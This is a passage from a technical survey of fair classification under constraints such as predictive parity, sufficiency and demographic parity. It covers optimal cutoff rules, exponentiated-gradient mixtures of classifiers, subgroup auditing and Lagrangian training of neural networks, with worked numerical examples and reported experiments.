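Zeng and colleagues prove that every optimal rule uses lower cutoffs if the lowest unconstrained precision of any group is at least as high as the highest base rate. This follows from the fixed-precision argument, because the best v is never below the lowest unconstrained precision. Under this condition, v is therefore at least as high as every group's base rate, and no group needs an upper cutoff. The condition holds for the lender with two equal groups, where the lowest unconstrained precision is 65% and the highest base rate is 60%. It also holds whenever no group's base rate exceeds the cost-based cutoff c, as when an employer has far more applicants than good candidates.

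The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It fails in the example, because 75% is less than 80%, but the optimal rule still has no upper cutoff once the small group makes up more than 7.4% of the population. The lender then accepts all of the small group and uses a cutoff of 0.6 for the large one. Zeng and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that no optimal rule uses only lower cutoffs if the condition fails by enough and the group with the lower precision is large enough. Their bound on that group's size is stricter than necessary. In the example, it would require the large group to be about 99.9% of the population, when 92.6% is enough.

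Their algorithm, FairBayes-DPP, estimates the scores and checks the condition. If it fails, they advise using another fairness measure. If it holds, the algorithm tries a range of cutoffs for one group, finds the matching cutoffs for the others by bisection and keeps the combination with the lowest risk. They tested it on 27 attributes in the CelebA photographs, with sex as the group, and only "young" violated the condition. For "attractive", the disparity fell from 0.169 to 0.075 while accuracy fell from 82.6% to 82.5%. (They measure disparity by adding up the distances between each group's precision and the overall precision.)

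In a simulation, the algorithm reduced the disparity from its unconstrained value of 0.113 to 0.038, and accuracy fell from 78.1% to 77.8%. Much of the remaining disparity is probably sampling noise, because the disparity measured on the test sets of 5,000 people was about 0.05 even when the true disparity was zero.

### Equalising the rate among those refused

Precision covers only the people a rule accepts. A stricter condition, called sufficiency, also requires the same share q of refused people in every group to have a positive label. A group with base rate b must then have an acceptance rate of (b − q)/(v − q), since the accepted and refused people together make up the group. So v and q determine how many people the lender accepts in each group, and therefore the risk. The lender then chooses the pair with the lowest risk among those that every group can achieve.

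The lender with two equal groups happens to satisfy sufficiency, because 30% of the people it refuses in each group would have repaid. Usually the groups' best rules at precision v give different values of q. The lender must then accept fewer people from one group than it could at that precision. Baumann and colleagues prove that in all but one of the groups, the best rule refuses someone with a higher score than someone it accepts. For instance, the lender might accept people above a cutoff only if they also win a coin toss.

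Sometimes no pair of v and q works. In the example with the small group, every score in that group is at least 0.6, so v and q would both have to be at least 0.6. But the large group's base rate, 0.5, must lie between v and q. The lender could avoid this contradiction only by accepting or refusing everyone in one group, which leaves one of the two rates undefined for that group.

*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) solves the problem exactly for scores that take finitely many values and mean the same thing in every group. For each acceptance rate, the most extreme pair (v, q) comes from accepting the highest scores, with a lottery at the cutoff. Mixing this rule with a coin toss with the same acceptance rate moves both v and q towards the group's base rate. The achievable pairs therefore fill every straight line from the base-rate point to the boundary, but the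 region they form is usually not convex. The paper's algorithm follows the boundary of the area shared by the groups' regions.

On US credit scores for black and white borrowers, the unconstrained rule was 88.2% accurate, with a precision of 91% for white borrowers and 79% for black borrowers. Requiring sufficiency reduced accuracy to 86.8%, and the rule for white borrowers could not be a cutoff. On COMPAS, the best rule selected black defendants with scores of 5 or more, but the rule for white defendants again had to be more complex than a cutoff. On Californian income data, where Benger and Ligett had to estimate the scores, accuracy fell only from 81.9% to 81.7%, and the remaining gaps in the two rates averaged less than half a percentage point.

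Sufficiency is harder to satisfy with more groups, because all their regions must overlap. Jiang and Dobriban tested five groups on the ACSIncome data, with a tolerance of 0.10 each on precision, the rate among those refused and the true positive rate. Accuracy fell from 78% to 57%. Even a rule fitted to the test data did no better, so the constraints caused the loss.

### Is the measure at fault, or exact equality?

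Refusing the applicants most likely to repay looks like a clear case of the levelling down that Mittelstadt and colleagues criticise. It makes the small group's loans less likely to be repaid, on average, and gives its strongest applicants a reason to hide their good qualities. If the rule decides which defendants to detain, an upper cutoff releases the most dangerous people in a group.

This result never occurs if the lender requires a precision of at least m in every group instead of exactly equal precision. The constraint E[f(η − m) | A = a] ≥ 0 is linear and needs no search over v. Its multiplier can only increase the coefficient of η, so the coefficient is always positive and the lender accepts people above a cutoff in every group. With a minimum of 76% in the example, the lender accepts everyone in the small group and everyone scoring above 0.52 in the large one, with a risk of 24.94%.

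The measure also contributes. Exact demographic parity always gives lower cutoffs, whereas predictive parity can force the lender to lower a group's average score.

Allowing a small gap in precision does not solve the problem. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the lender still refuses the top 9% of the small group, and the upper cutoff disappears only at a tolerance of about 3.7 points. Exact equality is the larger fault, but the remedy is to require a minimum precision in every group rather than to loosen the equality slightly. The drawback is that acceptance no longer implies the same chance of repayment in every group, which was the reason for equalising precision.

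A lender who insists on equal precision can instead forbid upper cutoffs. In the example, this raises the risk by only 0.57 percentage points but moves the burden to the large group. The lender accepts the strongest fifth of the small group (0.4% of the population) and refuses people in the large group with scores between 0.52 and 0.60 (7.7% of the population).

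## A limited family of classifiers: mixing several models

A lender usually picks a type of model, such as a linear rule or a small decision tree, and looks for the best model of that type rather than the best of all possible rules. Lotteries may then be necessary even if the population has no atoms, because such models cannot split regions of the population as freely as Lyapunov's theorem requires. A linear rule, for example, accepts everyone on one side of a line and refuses everyone on the other. The models' disparities and risks therefore need not form a convex set, and the best single fair model may be much worse than a lottery over several models.

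### A fair average of two unfair models

Suppose a family contains three models, the last of which refuses everybody.

| Model | Risk | Disparity | Lagrangian at price λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.20 | +0.2 | 0.20 + 0.2λ |
| h₂ | 0.30 | −0.1 | 0.30 − 0.1λ |
| h₃ | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Only h₃ satisfies demographic parity, so the best single fair model errs half the time. If the lender instead uses h₁ with probability 1/3 and h₂ with probability 2/3, the disparities cancel and the risk is 0.8/3, or about 0.267. At λ = 1/3, the Lagrangian is about 0.267 for both h₁ and h₂ and higher for h₃, so by weak duality no fair mixture has a lower risk. The duality gap for single models is about 0.5 − 0.267 = 0.233.

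The lottery matters only for applicants on whom h₁ and h₂ disagree. If the groups are of equal size, the models disagree on at least 15% of applicants, because their disparities differ by 0.3. They disagree on at most 50%, because one of them is wrong whenever they disagree.

Mixing helps here because the family contains models with disparities on both sides of zero. It would not help the earlier lender with evenly spread scores if that lender had to use the same cutoff for everyone. No such cutoff accepts a smaller share of group 1 than of group 0, so the lender could achieve parity only by accepting everybody, refusing everybody or choosing at random between the two, all of which have a risk of 50%.

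### The game over mixtures

Agarwal and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the best mixture in any family, provided that the lender can train a model from that family on weighted examples. They express fairness through conditional moments. A conditional moment is an average over people who meet some condition, such as the acceptance rate among members of group 1. Each constraint limits a linear combination of these moments. For demographic parity, the moments are each group's acceptance rate μ_a and the overall acceptance rate μ_*, and the constraints for each group are

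μ_a(h) − μ_*(h) ≤ ε and μ_*(h) − μ_a(h) ≤ ε.

The fairness constraints compare each group with the whole population. The difference between two groups can therefore be up to twice the user's bound, as *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on fairness methods, points out. If the two groups are of equal size, a bound of 0.05 allows a disparity of 0.10.

The lender chooses a distribution Q over the family, and the mixture's risk R(Q) and moments are averages over its models. Write γ_k for the left-hand side of constraint k and c_k for its limit. The Lagrangian is then

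L(Q,λ) = R(Q) + Σ_k λ_k(γ_k(Q) − c_k),

where the multipliers are non-negative and add up to at most B. In practice, the algorithm measures risk and moments on the training data. Even an infinite family can produce only finitely many different lists of decisions on a finite dataset, so the lender is choosing among lotteries over a finite list. Together with the cap B, this guarantees a saddle point, as explained earlier.

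### One round of the algorithm

The algorithm looks for the saddle point by playing the game repeatedly. It uses exponentiated gradient, which keeps a running total θ_k of how much the earlier models have violated each constraint. The totals start at zero, and each round has five steps.

1. Set the prices to λ_k = B exp(θ_k)/(1 + Σ_j exp(θ_j)), so that the constraints with the largest totals get the highest prices. The 1 in the denominator allows the prices to add up to less than B.
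2. Train a model h_t that minimises the Lagrangian at these prices.
3. Average all the models so far into a mixture Q̂, and average all the prices so far into λ̂.
4. Stop if neither player could gain more than a chosen amount ν by changing their part of the pair (Q̂, λ̂).
5. Otherwise, add η(γ_k(h_t) − c_k) to each total θ_k, where η is the step size, and start the next round.

Step 2 needs only a single model, since mixing cannot lower the Lagrangian at fixed prices. Finding it is a problem of cost-sensitive classification, in which every training example has its own cost for each decision. Under demographic parity, refusing person i costs 1 if they would repay and 0 if they would default. Accepting them costs

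1{Y_i = 0} + λ_a/p_a − Σ_b λ_b,

where a is the person's group and 1{Y_i = 0} is 1 for a person who would default and 0 otherwise. Here λ_a is the price on the group's rate being too high minus the price on its being too low. With two groups, the terms after the first reduce to λ/p_1 for group 1 and −λ/p_0 for group 0, where λ is the price of a unit of disparity.

At λ = 1/3 with groups of equal size, accepting a member of group 1 adds 2/3 to the loss. For someone in group 1 who would repay, the loss is then 2/3 if they are accepted and 1 if they are refused. Only the difference matters, so this person becomes a training example with the label "accept" and a weight of 1/3. Someone in group 1 who would default gets the label "refuse" and a weight of 5/3. In group 0 the weights are reversed, with 5/3 for people who would repay and 1/3 for people who would default. If λ rises above 1/2, accepting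 anyone in group 1 gives a larger loss than refusing them, so even people who would repay get the label "refuse".

Any learning algorithm that accepts weighted examples can do this without modification. The groups affect only the training costs, so the resulting models do not need an applicant's group as an input.

The test in step 4 is also easy to compute. Finding the lender's best reply to λ̂ requires training one more model. The other player's best reply to Q̂ is to set the multiplier on the most violated constraint to B and the others to zero, or to set them all to zero if Q̂ violates no constraint.

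The three-model family shows why the algorithm returns an average. The table records a run with constraints D ≤ 0 and −D ≤ 0, B = 1 and η = 1.

| Round | Price λ | Model trained | Its disparity | Disparity of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | h₁ | +0.2 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.13 | h₁ | +0.2 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.26 | h₁ | +0.2 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 0.38 | h₂ | −0.1 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.32 | h₁ | +0.2 | 0.140 |
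| 6 | 0.43 | h₂ | −0.1 | 0.100 |
| 7 | 0.38 | h₂ | −0.1 | 0.071 |

From round 5 onwards, the algorithm repeats the sequence h₁, h₂, h₂. After 1,000 rounds it has trained h₁ 335 times and h₂ 665 times. The average of these 1,000 models has a disparity of 0.0005 and a risk of 0.2665, very close to the optimum. But the last model trained is h₂, with a disparity of −0.1, and one more round would give h₁, with a disparity of +0.2. A lender who kept only the final model would get an unfair one however long the algorithm ran.

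### How many rounds and how much data

Agarwal and colleagues prove that after t rounds neither player can gain more than

B log(|K| + 1)/(ηt) + ηρ²B,

where |K| is the number of constraints and ρ is the largest amount by which any model violates or satisfies a constraint. The first term comes from starting without knowing the right prices, and it shrinks with every round. The second comes from the jumps in the price, and only a smaller step size reduces it. In the run above, the terms are 0.001 and 0.04 after 1,000 rounds. The actual figure is about 0.004, mostly because the average price is 0.376 instead of 1/3.

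With the step size ν/(2ρ²B), the algorithm stops within 4ρ²B² log(|K| + 1)/ν² rounds. Halving ν quadruples this bound, but adding constraints has little effect. For demographic parity, going from two groups to 100 multiplies the bound by only 3.3. The bound is very conservative. With two groups, B = 10 and ν = 0.01, and taking ρ = 2, its general upper limit, the bound is 26 million rounds, each of which trains a model.

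The lender also wants the mixture to be accurate and fair for future applicants. Let Q⋆ be the best fair mixture for the whole population. With high probability, the algorithm's mixture satisfies

R(Q̂) ≤ R(Q⋆) + 2ν + Õ(n^(−α)),

γ_k(Q̂) ≤ c_k + (1 + 2ν)/B + Σ_j |M_kj| Õ(n_j^(−α)).

The terms with ν come from stopping before the exact saddle point, and the division by B comes from the cap on the Lagrange multipliers. The other terms are sampling error. n is the number of training examples, n_j is the number that meet the condition of moment j, and M_kj is the coefficient of that moment in constraint k. Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors. For most common families α is 1/2, so the sampling error for a group with 100 examples is about ten times that for a group with 10,000. The guarantee assumes the lender has loosened each constraint on the training data enough to allow for this error.

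The term (1 + 2ν)/B is often far too loose. In the example it is slightly more than 1, which rules out nothing. But if B exceeds the optimal multiplier λ⋆, as it does here, the violation on the training data is at most 2ν/(B − λ⋆). This bound follows from the two players' stopping conditions and the fact that each unit of disparity can reduce the risk by at most λ⋆. In the example, the bound is 0.013.

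To make the optimisation error as small as the sampling error, Agarwal and colleagues let B grow with √n and ν shrink with 1/√n. The number of rounds in their guarantee then grows with n². The guarantee also requires each trained model to minimise the Lagrangian exactly. Common learning algorithms are not guaranteed to do this, because they minimise a smooth substitute for the error rate. Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026), in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, allow each model's Lagrangian to exceed the minimum by up to τ, and show that this adds at most τ to the bound on the players' gains.

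### Experiments from 2018 to 2026

In 2018, Agarwal and colleagues tested the algorithm on Adult, COMPAS, a study of who passes the US bar exam and a Dutch census. The datasets had between 7,918 and 60,420 people. They trained logistic regressions and boosted decision trees on 75% of each dataset and evaluated them on the rest. The tolerances ranged from 0.001 to 0.1, and every method could use the group as a feature.

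They compared the algorithm with the method of Hardt and colleagues, which adjusts a trained model, for both demographic parity and equalised odds. For demographic parity, they also compared it with two methods that change the training data. One reweights examples so that group and label become independent, and the other changes the labels of examples close to the decision boundary.

The mixtures generally matched or beat all three other methods. Adjusting a finished model removed the disparity but sometimes led to more errors. Reweighting gave good trade-offs but often left substantial disparity, while relabelling was often less accurate and less fair than some other method. Most methods could reduce disparity greatly with little loss of accuracy, though on the Dutch census the error rate rose noticeably.

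A newer benchmark, *Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026), is less favourable. It compared eight fairness methods on four datasets, mainly after replacing the training data with artificial records, generated with added noise to protect the privacy of the people in the original data. Exponentiated gradient consistently reduced disparity while largely preserving accuracy, but the reductions were moderate. In 79% of 11,088 comparisons, the better of two methods that adjust a finished model came closer to perfect accuracy and zero disparity than the better of exponentiated gradient and grid search.

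Tuning the training methods did not reverse this result. Angelozzi and Arcolezi suggest that adjusting predictions is more robust to noise than learning a fair model from noisy data, so their ranking may not apply to lenders who train on real records. One of the two winning methods, the equalised-odds adjustment, also needs each applicant's group at decision time, but the mixtures do not.

*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares exponentiated gradient with a model pretrained for tabular data, using census records from Alabama. When age defined the groups, exponentiated gradient gave better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness under equalised odds and equal opportunity, while the pretrained model was competitive under demographic parity. But exponentiated gradient was much worse at ranking people, measured by the chance that a random person with a positive label gets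 a higher score than a random person with a negative one. A mixture of two yes-or-no models has at most four acceptance probabilities, so many people get the same score. Poor ranking matters to a lender that sets interest rates by risk, but not to one that only accepts or refuses applicants.

The 2018 algorithm handles two labels and usually one fairness measure at a time. Boubekraoui and colleagues extend it to several labels and several measures. For each training example, their version gives every label a weight that combines accuracy with the constraints, each scaled by its Lagrange multiplier. It then trains the next model to predict the label with the highest weight. They tested it on seven datasets with several labels and three with two labels, and reported fairness improvements of up to 92%.

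### Grid search for a single model

Some lenders need a single fixed model, even if it is less accurate or slightly unfair. For them, Agarwal and colleagues propose training one model at each point on a grid of Lagrange multipliers and choosing the model with the best trade-off. With two groups, demographic parity needs only a one-dimensional grid, because the amounts added to the loss for accepting someone from each group, δ_1 and δ_0, satisfy p_1δ_1 + p_0δ_0 = 0. Equalised odds needs a two-dimensional grid, with one dimension for each label.

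The grid quickly becomes too large as the number of groups grows, as in the earlier case of several sensitive attributes. Four groups need three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalised odds, and here every grid point requires training another model.

Grid search can also fail with only one Lagrange multiplier. In the three-model family, multipliers below 1/3 give h₁ and those above it give h₂, so no grid, however fine, finds h₃. With a tolerance of 0.05 in either direction, the grid still fails because neither h₁ nor h₂ is within the tolerance, but a mixture that is within it has a risk of 0.25. At a tolerance of 0.1, the grid finds h₂, with a risk of 0.30, but the best mixture has a risk of 0.233.

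Zhang and colleagues suggest getting a deterministic model from the multi-class version of their algorithm by fixing the multiplier at its average and training once more. This method has the same weakness. After the 1,000 rounds above, the average multiplier is 0.376, so the final model would be h₂, which has a disparity of −0.1.

The jumps matter less in a family with many models close to the lower envelope, because a small change in the multiplier then leads to a similar model. This may explain why, in the 2018 experiments, grid search sometimes missed the lowest disparities on the training data but performed almost as well as the mixtures on the test data. However, Angelozzi and Arcolezi found that grid search was mostly indistinguishable from using no fairness method on their synthetic data.

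### Too many subgroups to list

The employer who accepted only white women and black men satisfied demographic parity for race and for sex while excluding everyone else. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, call this fairness gerrymandering and try to prevent it for a very large number of subgroups at once. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), experiments in 2019 found that common methods often satisfy fairness constraints for each attribute but substantially violate them for combinations of attributes.

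Protecting every conceivable subgroup is impossible, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the people it misclassifies. Kearns and colleagues therefore protect only subgroups that a simple function of the protected attributes can describe, such as a linear rule. For predictive equality, they require

P(in subgroup g and Y = 0) × |FPR(g) − FPR| ≤ γ,

where FPR is the false positive rate over the whole population and FPR(g) is the rate in the subgroup. The first factor prevents tiny subgroups from dominating the problem, but it also gives them little protection. If γ = 0.005 and the people in a subgroup with a negative label make up 1% of the population, their false positive rate may differ from the overall rate by 50 percentage points.

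Even checking a finished classifier for unfair subgroups is difficult. Suppose the classifier accepts half of all applicants. If membership in some subgroup predicts the classifier's decisions better than chance, then that subgroup or its complement has an unusual acceptance rate, and a large subgroup with an unusual rate helps predict the decisions. Finding an unfair subgroup is therefore as hard as learning to predict the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can do this in the worst case, even for simple types of subgroup. But ordinary learning methods often work well on real data, so an auditor can use them to search for unfair subgroups.

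Kearns and colleagues build this search into the game. The second player, the Auditor, trains a model to find the most unfairly treated subgroup and puts the whole multiplier budget C on that subgroup's constraint. The first player, the Learner, then trains a classifier using that multiplier. This avoids updating a total for every constraint in every round, as the algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues does, which is impractical with billions of subgroups. Strong duality still holds because a finite dataset allows only finitely many distinct classifiers and subgroups.

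In one version of the algorithm, the Learner adds random noise to the accumulated costs before training, and the Auditor responds to the resulting distribution of classifiers. If the training methods are perfect, the result has an error within ν of the lowest possible, and its fairness violations exceed γ by at most a multiple of ν. The algorithm takes 4√n ln(2/δ)/ν⁴ rounds, where n is the number of examples and δ is the permitted probability of failure. For n = 1,994, ν = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 6.6 million rounds, and each round trains many classifiers.

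Kearns and colleagues therefore used a simpler version, fictitious play, in their experiments. Each player responds to the average of the other's past choices and trains only one or two models per round. Fictitious play is guaranteed to converge only in the limit, with no useful bound on the number of rounds.

They tested it on records of 1,994 US communities, predicting which had high rates of violent crime. The classifiers were linear rules on 122 features, and the subgroups were linear rules on 18 attributes, mostly related to race. Most runs had settled after 6,000 to 8,000 rounds. The error rate ranged from 21%, when the Auditor found no unfairness, to 12%, when the worst violation it found was 0.025. A violation of that size could mean a gap of ten percentage points affecting a quarter of all communities. Predicting low crime everywhere would give an error rate of about 30%.

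These figures come from the data the algorithm trained on. The Auditor also used regression to search for subgroups, so it may have missed some that were treated worse.

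## Neural networks trained with multipliers

The algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues trains a new model every time the multipliers change, and its guarantee assumes that each model minimises the Lagrangian. Neither is realistic for a large neural network, so developers instead alternate between updating the network and updating the multipliers. They change the network's weights (its adjustable parameters) slightly to lower the Lagrangian. They then raise the multiplier on any constraint the network violates and lower it on any constraint the network satisfies with room to spare.

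Acceptance and error rates have no useful gradient, because a tiny change in the weights usually changes no decision on the training data. Developers therefore replace these rates with smooth surrogates. Risk and disparity are also nonconvex functions of the weights, so the game may have no saddle point with a single network.

### A model with one weight

Suppose a model has a single weight θ between −1 and 1, a disparity of 0.1θ and a risk of 0.3 − 0.1θ². The only fair model is θ = 0, with a risk of 0.30. The Lagrangian is

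L(θ,λ) = 0.3 − 0.1θ² + 0.1λθ.

The Lagrangian is strictly concave in θ for every λ, so its minimum is always at θ = −1 or θ = 1, and neither of these models is fair. Alternating gradient steps that start close to θ = 0 move away from it. The dual value is 0.20, at λ = 0, so the duality gap is 0.10.

Choosing between θ = −1 and θ = 1 with a fair coin gives no disparity and a risk of 0.20. Averaging the two weights gives θ = 0 and a risk of 0.30, so averaging the weights of several networks cannot replace randomising between their decisions.

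In *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018) give a similar example with two weights. They conclude that training a network by gradient steps, as if the problem were convex, will not reliably find a saddle point, because one may not exist.

### True rates for one player only

Suppose a model accepts people whose output s is above zero. To limit the acceptance rate, a developer could count each person as max(0, 1 + s) instead of 1 if accepted and 0 if refused. This count is never below the true one, so keeping the average of these counts within the limit also keeps the true rate within it. But an accepted person with s = 2 counts as three people, and a refused person with s = −0.5 counts as half a person, so limiting this average can be much stricter than limiting the true rate.

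Cotter and colleagues observed that only one player needs the stand-in. The player who chooses the weights needs gradients, but the player who chooses the multipliers only needs to know how large each violation is. Let v_i(θ) be the amount by which a model violates constraint i, and let ṽ_i(θ) be a smooth upper bound on it. With m constraints, the multiplier player chooses non-negative numbers w_0, …, w_m that add up to 1. The weights player then minimises

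w_0ℓ(θ) + w_1ṽ_1(θ) + … + w_mṽ_m(θ),

where ℓ is the training loss, while the multiplier player maximises

w_1v_1(θ) + … + w_mv_m(θ).

The usual Lagrange multiplier on constraint i is w_i/w_0. The multiplier player gains nothing from w_0, so it prefers to put all the weight there only when the model satisfies every constraint.

### Why one player must minimise swap regret

The two players no longer have opposite payoffs, so the minimax theorem does not apply. A Nash equilibrium, in which each player's lottery is a best response to the other's, still exists under mild conditions. But finding one in a general game of this kind is PPAD-complete, so researchers do not expect an efficient method to exist.

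Cotter and colleagues prove that a weaker equilibrium is enough, a type of correlated equilibrium. It is a joint distribution over models and multipliers, which the players can build up by recording many rounds of play. It has to meet two conditions, each up to a small error:

- The weights player could not have done better by using one fixed model in every round. This is called low external regret.
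- The multiplier player could not have done better by a consistent substitution, such as moving to constraint 1 whatever it had put on the objective. This is called low swap regret.

The second condition is stricter because the final classifier draws the model from each round with probability proportional to w_0 in that round. The weights player's payoff counts the training loss in the same proportion, so this is the average loss that the theory can bound. The constraints must then hold for the same weighted average.

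Low external regret does not ensure this. Suppose the constraints are D ≤ 0 and −D ≤ 0, and two models with disparities of 0.1 and −0.1 alternate. The multiplier player puts all its weight on the objective when facing the first model and on the second constraint when facing the second model, which gains it an average of 0.05 per round. Any fixed choice would have gained zero, so the player has no external regret. But the final classifier consists only of the first model, so its disparity is 0.1 and it violates the first constraint.

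Swap regret detects the problem, because moving the weight from the objective to the first constraint would have earned an extra 0.05 per round. In general, moving the objective's weight w_0 to constraint i gains the average of w_0v_i. If no swap gains more than ε, the final classifier violates each constraint by at most ε divided by the average of w_0.

That average could be small. If some model satisfies every stand-in constraint with margin γ and the training loss varies by at most B, the average is at least about γ/(γ + B). With γ = 0.05 and B = 1, the permitted violation is 21 times the regret.

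The guarantee on the training loss compares the final classifier only with the best model that satisfies the stand-in constraints, which may be worse than the best model that satisfies the true ones. In theory, then, the method is no better than using stand-ins for both players. Any advantage has to come from the extra models that the true constraints allow.

Both kinds of regret shrink in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds if the loss and the stand-ins are convex in the weights. Convexity can hold for linear models but generally fails for neural networks. Cotter and colleagues still recommend the same updates for networks, without a guarantee, and rely on a second step to select the good networks.

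### From 100 models to m + 1

In the second step, the developer saves T models during training and measures the true violations of each. A linear program then finds the probabilities p_1, …, p_T that minimise the average loss while keeping the average violation of every constraint at or below ε. An optimal solution needs at most m + 1 models, by the counting argument given earlier. If the original mixture satisfies these limits, the new mixture's average loss is no higher.

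Cotter and colleagues tested the method on the Adult data with linear models. They required the true positive rate for each of four classes (women, men, black people and white people) to be at least 95% of the overall rate, and saved 100 models per run. The table gives results on the 16,281 test examples. The last two columns show each class's true positive rate as a percentage of the overall rate.

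| Method | Models used | Error | Women | Black people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1 | 14.2% | 89.5% | 81.6% |
| Stand-ins for both players | 100 | 16.3% | 114% | 126% |
| The same after the linear program | 3 | 15.5% | 106% | 111% |
| Stand-ins for the weights player only | 100 | 14.4% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| The same after the linear program | 3 | 14.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

When both players used stand-ins for the true rates, the models overshot the target and made more errors. Giving the multiplier player the true rates removed almost all of the extra errors. The final mixture of three models was as accurate as the unconstrained model and met the 95% target on the training data, but fell slightly short on the test data. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, a longer journal version, covers a wider range of goals and has more experiments.

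Their one experiment with a neural network did not concern fairness. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits in four corrupted versions of a dataset, aiming to minimise the highest of the four losses. With four constraints, the solution could have been a mixture of five networks, but the linear program put all the probability on one.

### What a rich class of networks guarantees

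The second approach relies on the fact that large networks can approximate almost any function. In *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, Chamon and Ribeiro (2020) compare networks with a larger class of functions, which has no duality gap because the class is convex and the losses are convex in the model's output. Later work replaces this convexity argument with Lyapunov's theorem, which allows non-convex losses.

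Let ν now be the approximation error, so that for every function in the larger class some network's output is always within ν of it. Let K be the most that any loss can change per unit of output. The duality gap for networks is then at most

(1 + Λ)Kν,

where Λ is the sum of the optimal multipliers for the larger class when every limit is tighter by Kν. The proof takes three steps.

1. Every network belongs to the larger class, so minimising the Lagrangian over networks alone cannot give a lower value. The dual value for networks is therefore at least P, the constrained optimum of the larger class.
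2. Tightening every limit by Kν raises that optimum by at most ΛKν.
3. Some network is within ν of the best function under the tighter limits. Its losses differ from that function's by at most Kν, so it meets the original limits, and its objective is at most P + (1 + Λ)Kν.

With K = 1 and ν = 0.01, the bound is 0.015 if the multipliers sum to 0.5 and 0.21 if they sum to 20. A rich class of networks therefore helps least when meeting the constraints increases the loss most.

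The proof requires a network that satisfies the constraints with some slack. It also requires a finite K, which rules out the true error rate because its loss jumps from 0 to 1 at the cutoff, so the result covers only the stand-ins. A steeper stand-in follows the jump more closely but has a higher K. For example, the sigmoid 1/(1 + exp(−αs)) has a maximum slope of α/4, so doubling α doubles its contribution to K.

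Chamon and Ribeiro tested a small network on the Adult data. When they trained it without a constraint, reversing a person's recorded gender changed the prediction for about 8% of the test set. When they trained it with a limit on how much the reversal could change each person's prediction, more than 99% of predictions stayed the same. They acknowledge that in such a simple case, hiding gender during training could achieve the same result.

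Each person in the training data had their own multiplier, and the multipliers were highest for the people whose predictions were hardest to make independent of gender. The 20% of people with the highest multipliers included a noticeably larger share of non-white, foreign-born and married people than the data as a whole.

This constraint differs from the four group measures because a rule that ignores gender satisfies it perfectly but can still accept men and women at very different rates.

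### Equalities

The second step of the proof fails when demographic parity is imposed as an exact equality, because an equality cannot be tightened. Barthakur and Chamon therefore add another term to the bound, which depends on how far the weights of a nearly fair model can be from those of an exactly fair one and on how quickly the model's output changes with its weights. This term can be large if loosening the constraint slightly allows models with completely different weights.

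Their result does not need convex losses. It requires that the data have no atoms and that the models approximate an optimal solution in a decomposable class, where Lyapunov's theorem gives a zero duality gap. The losses must still have a finite K, so the guarantee again applies to smooth surrogate losses.

In their COMPAS experiment, they replaced the acceptance rates with sigmoids and took one gradient step on the weights between multiplier updates. They repeated this over ten random splits. The exact constraint gave the lowest disparity. A tolerance of 0.0001 gave similar disparities and almost identical multipliers, so the numerical problems they warn about did not appear at that level. A tolerance of 0.01 gave noticeably higher disparity.

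Demographic parity requires the acceptance rate to be equal across groups but doesn't set its value. In further experiments, fixing the rate at 50% for every group gave the same test accuracy as demographic parity, with similar disparities. Fixing it at 10% or 90% produced models that gave nearly everyone the same prediction.

### Is a single network nearly feasible?

A trained network can violate the constraints even when the duality gap is small. In the one-weight example, a slightly different risk function could make the gap tiny while the two Lagrangian minimisers kept their disparities of 0.1 and −0.1. In *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024) rule this out under stronger assumptions by proving that every network that minimises the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers has nearly the same constraint values as the best function in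 the larger class.

The key assumption is that the objective is strongly convex, curving upwards by at least μ in every direction, so the Lagrangian has only one minimiser in the larger class. The minimising network's Lagrangian is within (1 + Λ)Kν of the minimum for the larger class, where Λ is now the sum of the networks' own multipliers. Because of the curvature, the network lies within √(2(1 + Λ)Kν/μ) of the larger class's minimiser, and its constraint values differ from the minimiser's by at most K times that distance.

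If K, μ and Λ all equal 1, an approximation error of 0.01 allows the constraint values to differ by up to 0.2, and an error of 0.0001 allows up to 0.02. The full bound is larger because the optimal multipliers for networks and for the larger class differ slightly. To limit that difference, Elenter and colleagues also assume that the losses are smooth, that some function satisfies the constraints by a wide margin, and that no constraint is redundant at the optimum.

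The true error rate is linear in the decision, so it lacks this curvature, and using a larger network does not add it. In the earlier equalised odds example, the multipliers cancel the loss from every decision about group 1, so a network of any size could refuse everyone in that group and still minimise the Lagrangian. A smooth, strongly convex training loss removes these ties between decisions, but it also changes the optimisation problem.

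Elenter and colleagues tested their theory on COMPAS with a two-layer network. They limited how much its predictions could change, on average, when a person's recorded gender or race changed. Late in training, the network violated at least one constraint in 85% of iterations, so stopping at an arbitrary iteration would usually have produced an infeasible model. But the violations were small enough that the last network was never far from a random mixture of earlier ones, and its accuracy was similar. Giving the network more information about each person made the class of models richer and reduced the largest violation by up to a factor of ten.

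### Augmented Lagrangians

Another way to get a single model is to change the penalty. For an equality constraint, the augmented Lagrangian is

R(θ) + λD(θ) + αD(θ)²,

with α above zero. In the one-weight example with λ = 0, this equals 0.3 + (0.01α − 0.1)θ². Once α exceeds 10, the function curves upwards and its minimum is the fair model at θ = 0. In the picture of points and lines, the straight line becomes a parabola that can reach into a dent between two points.

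An augmented Lagrangian closes the gap between the dual value and the risk of the best single model. It can find the best fair model in a family, but it cannot make that model as accurate as a mixture. The fair model still has a risk of 0.30, while the coin toss has a risk of 0.20.

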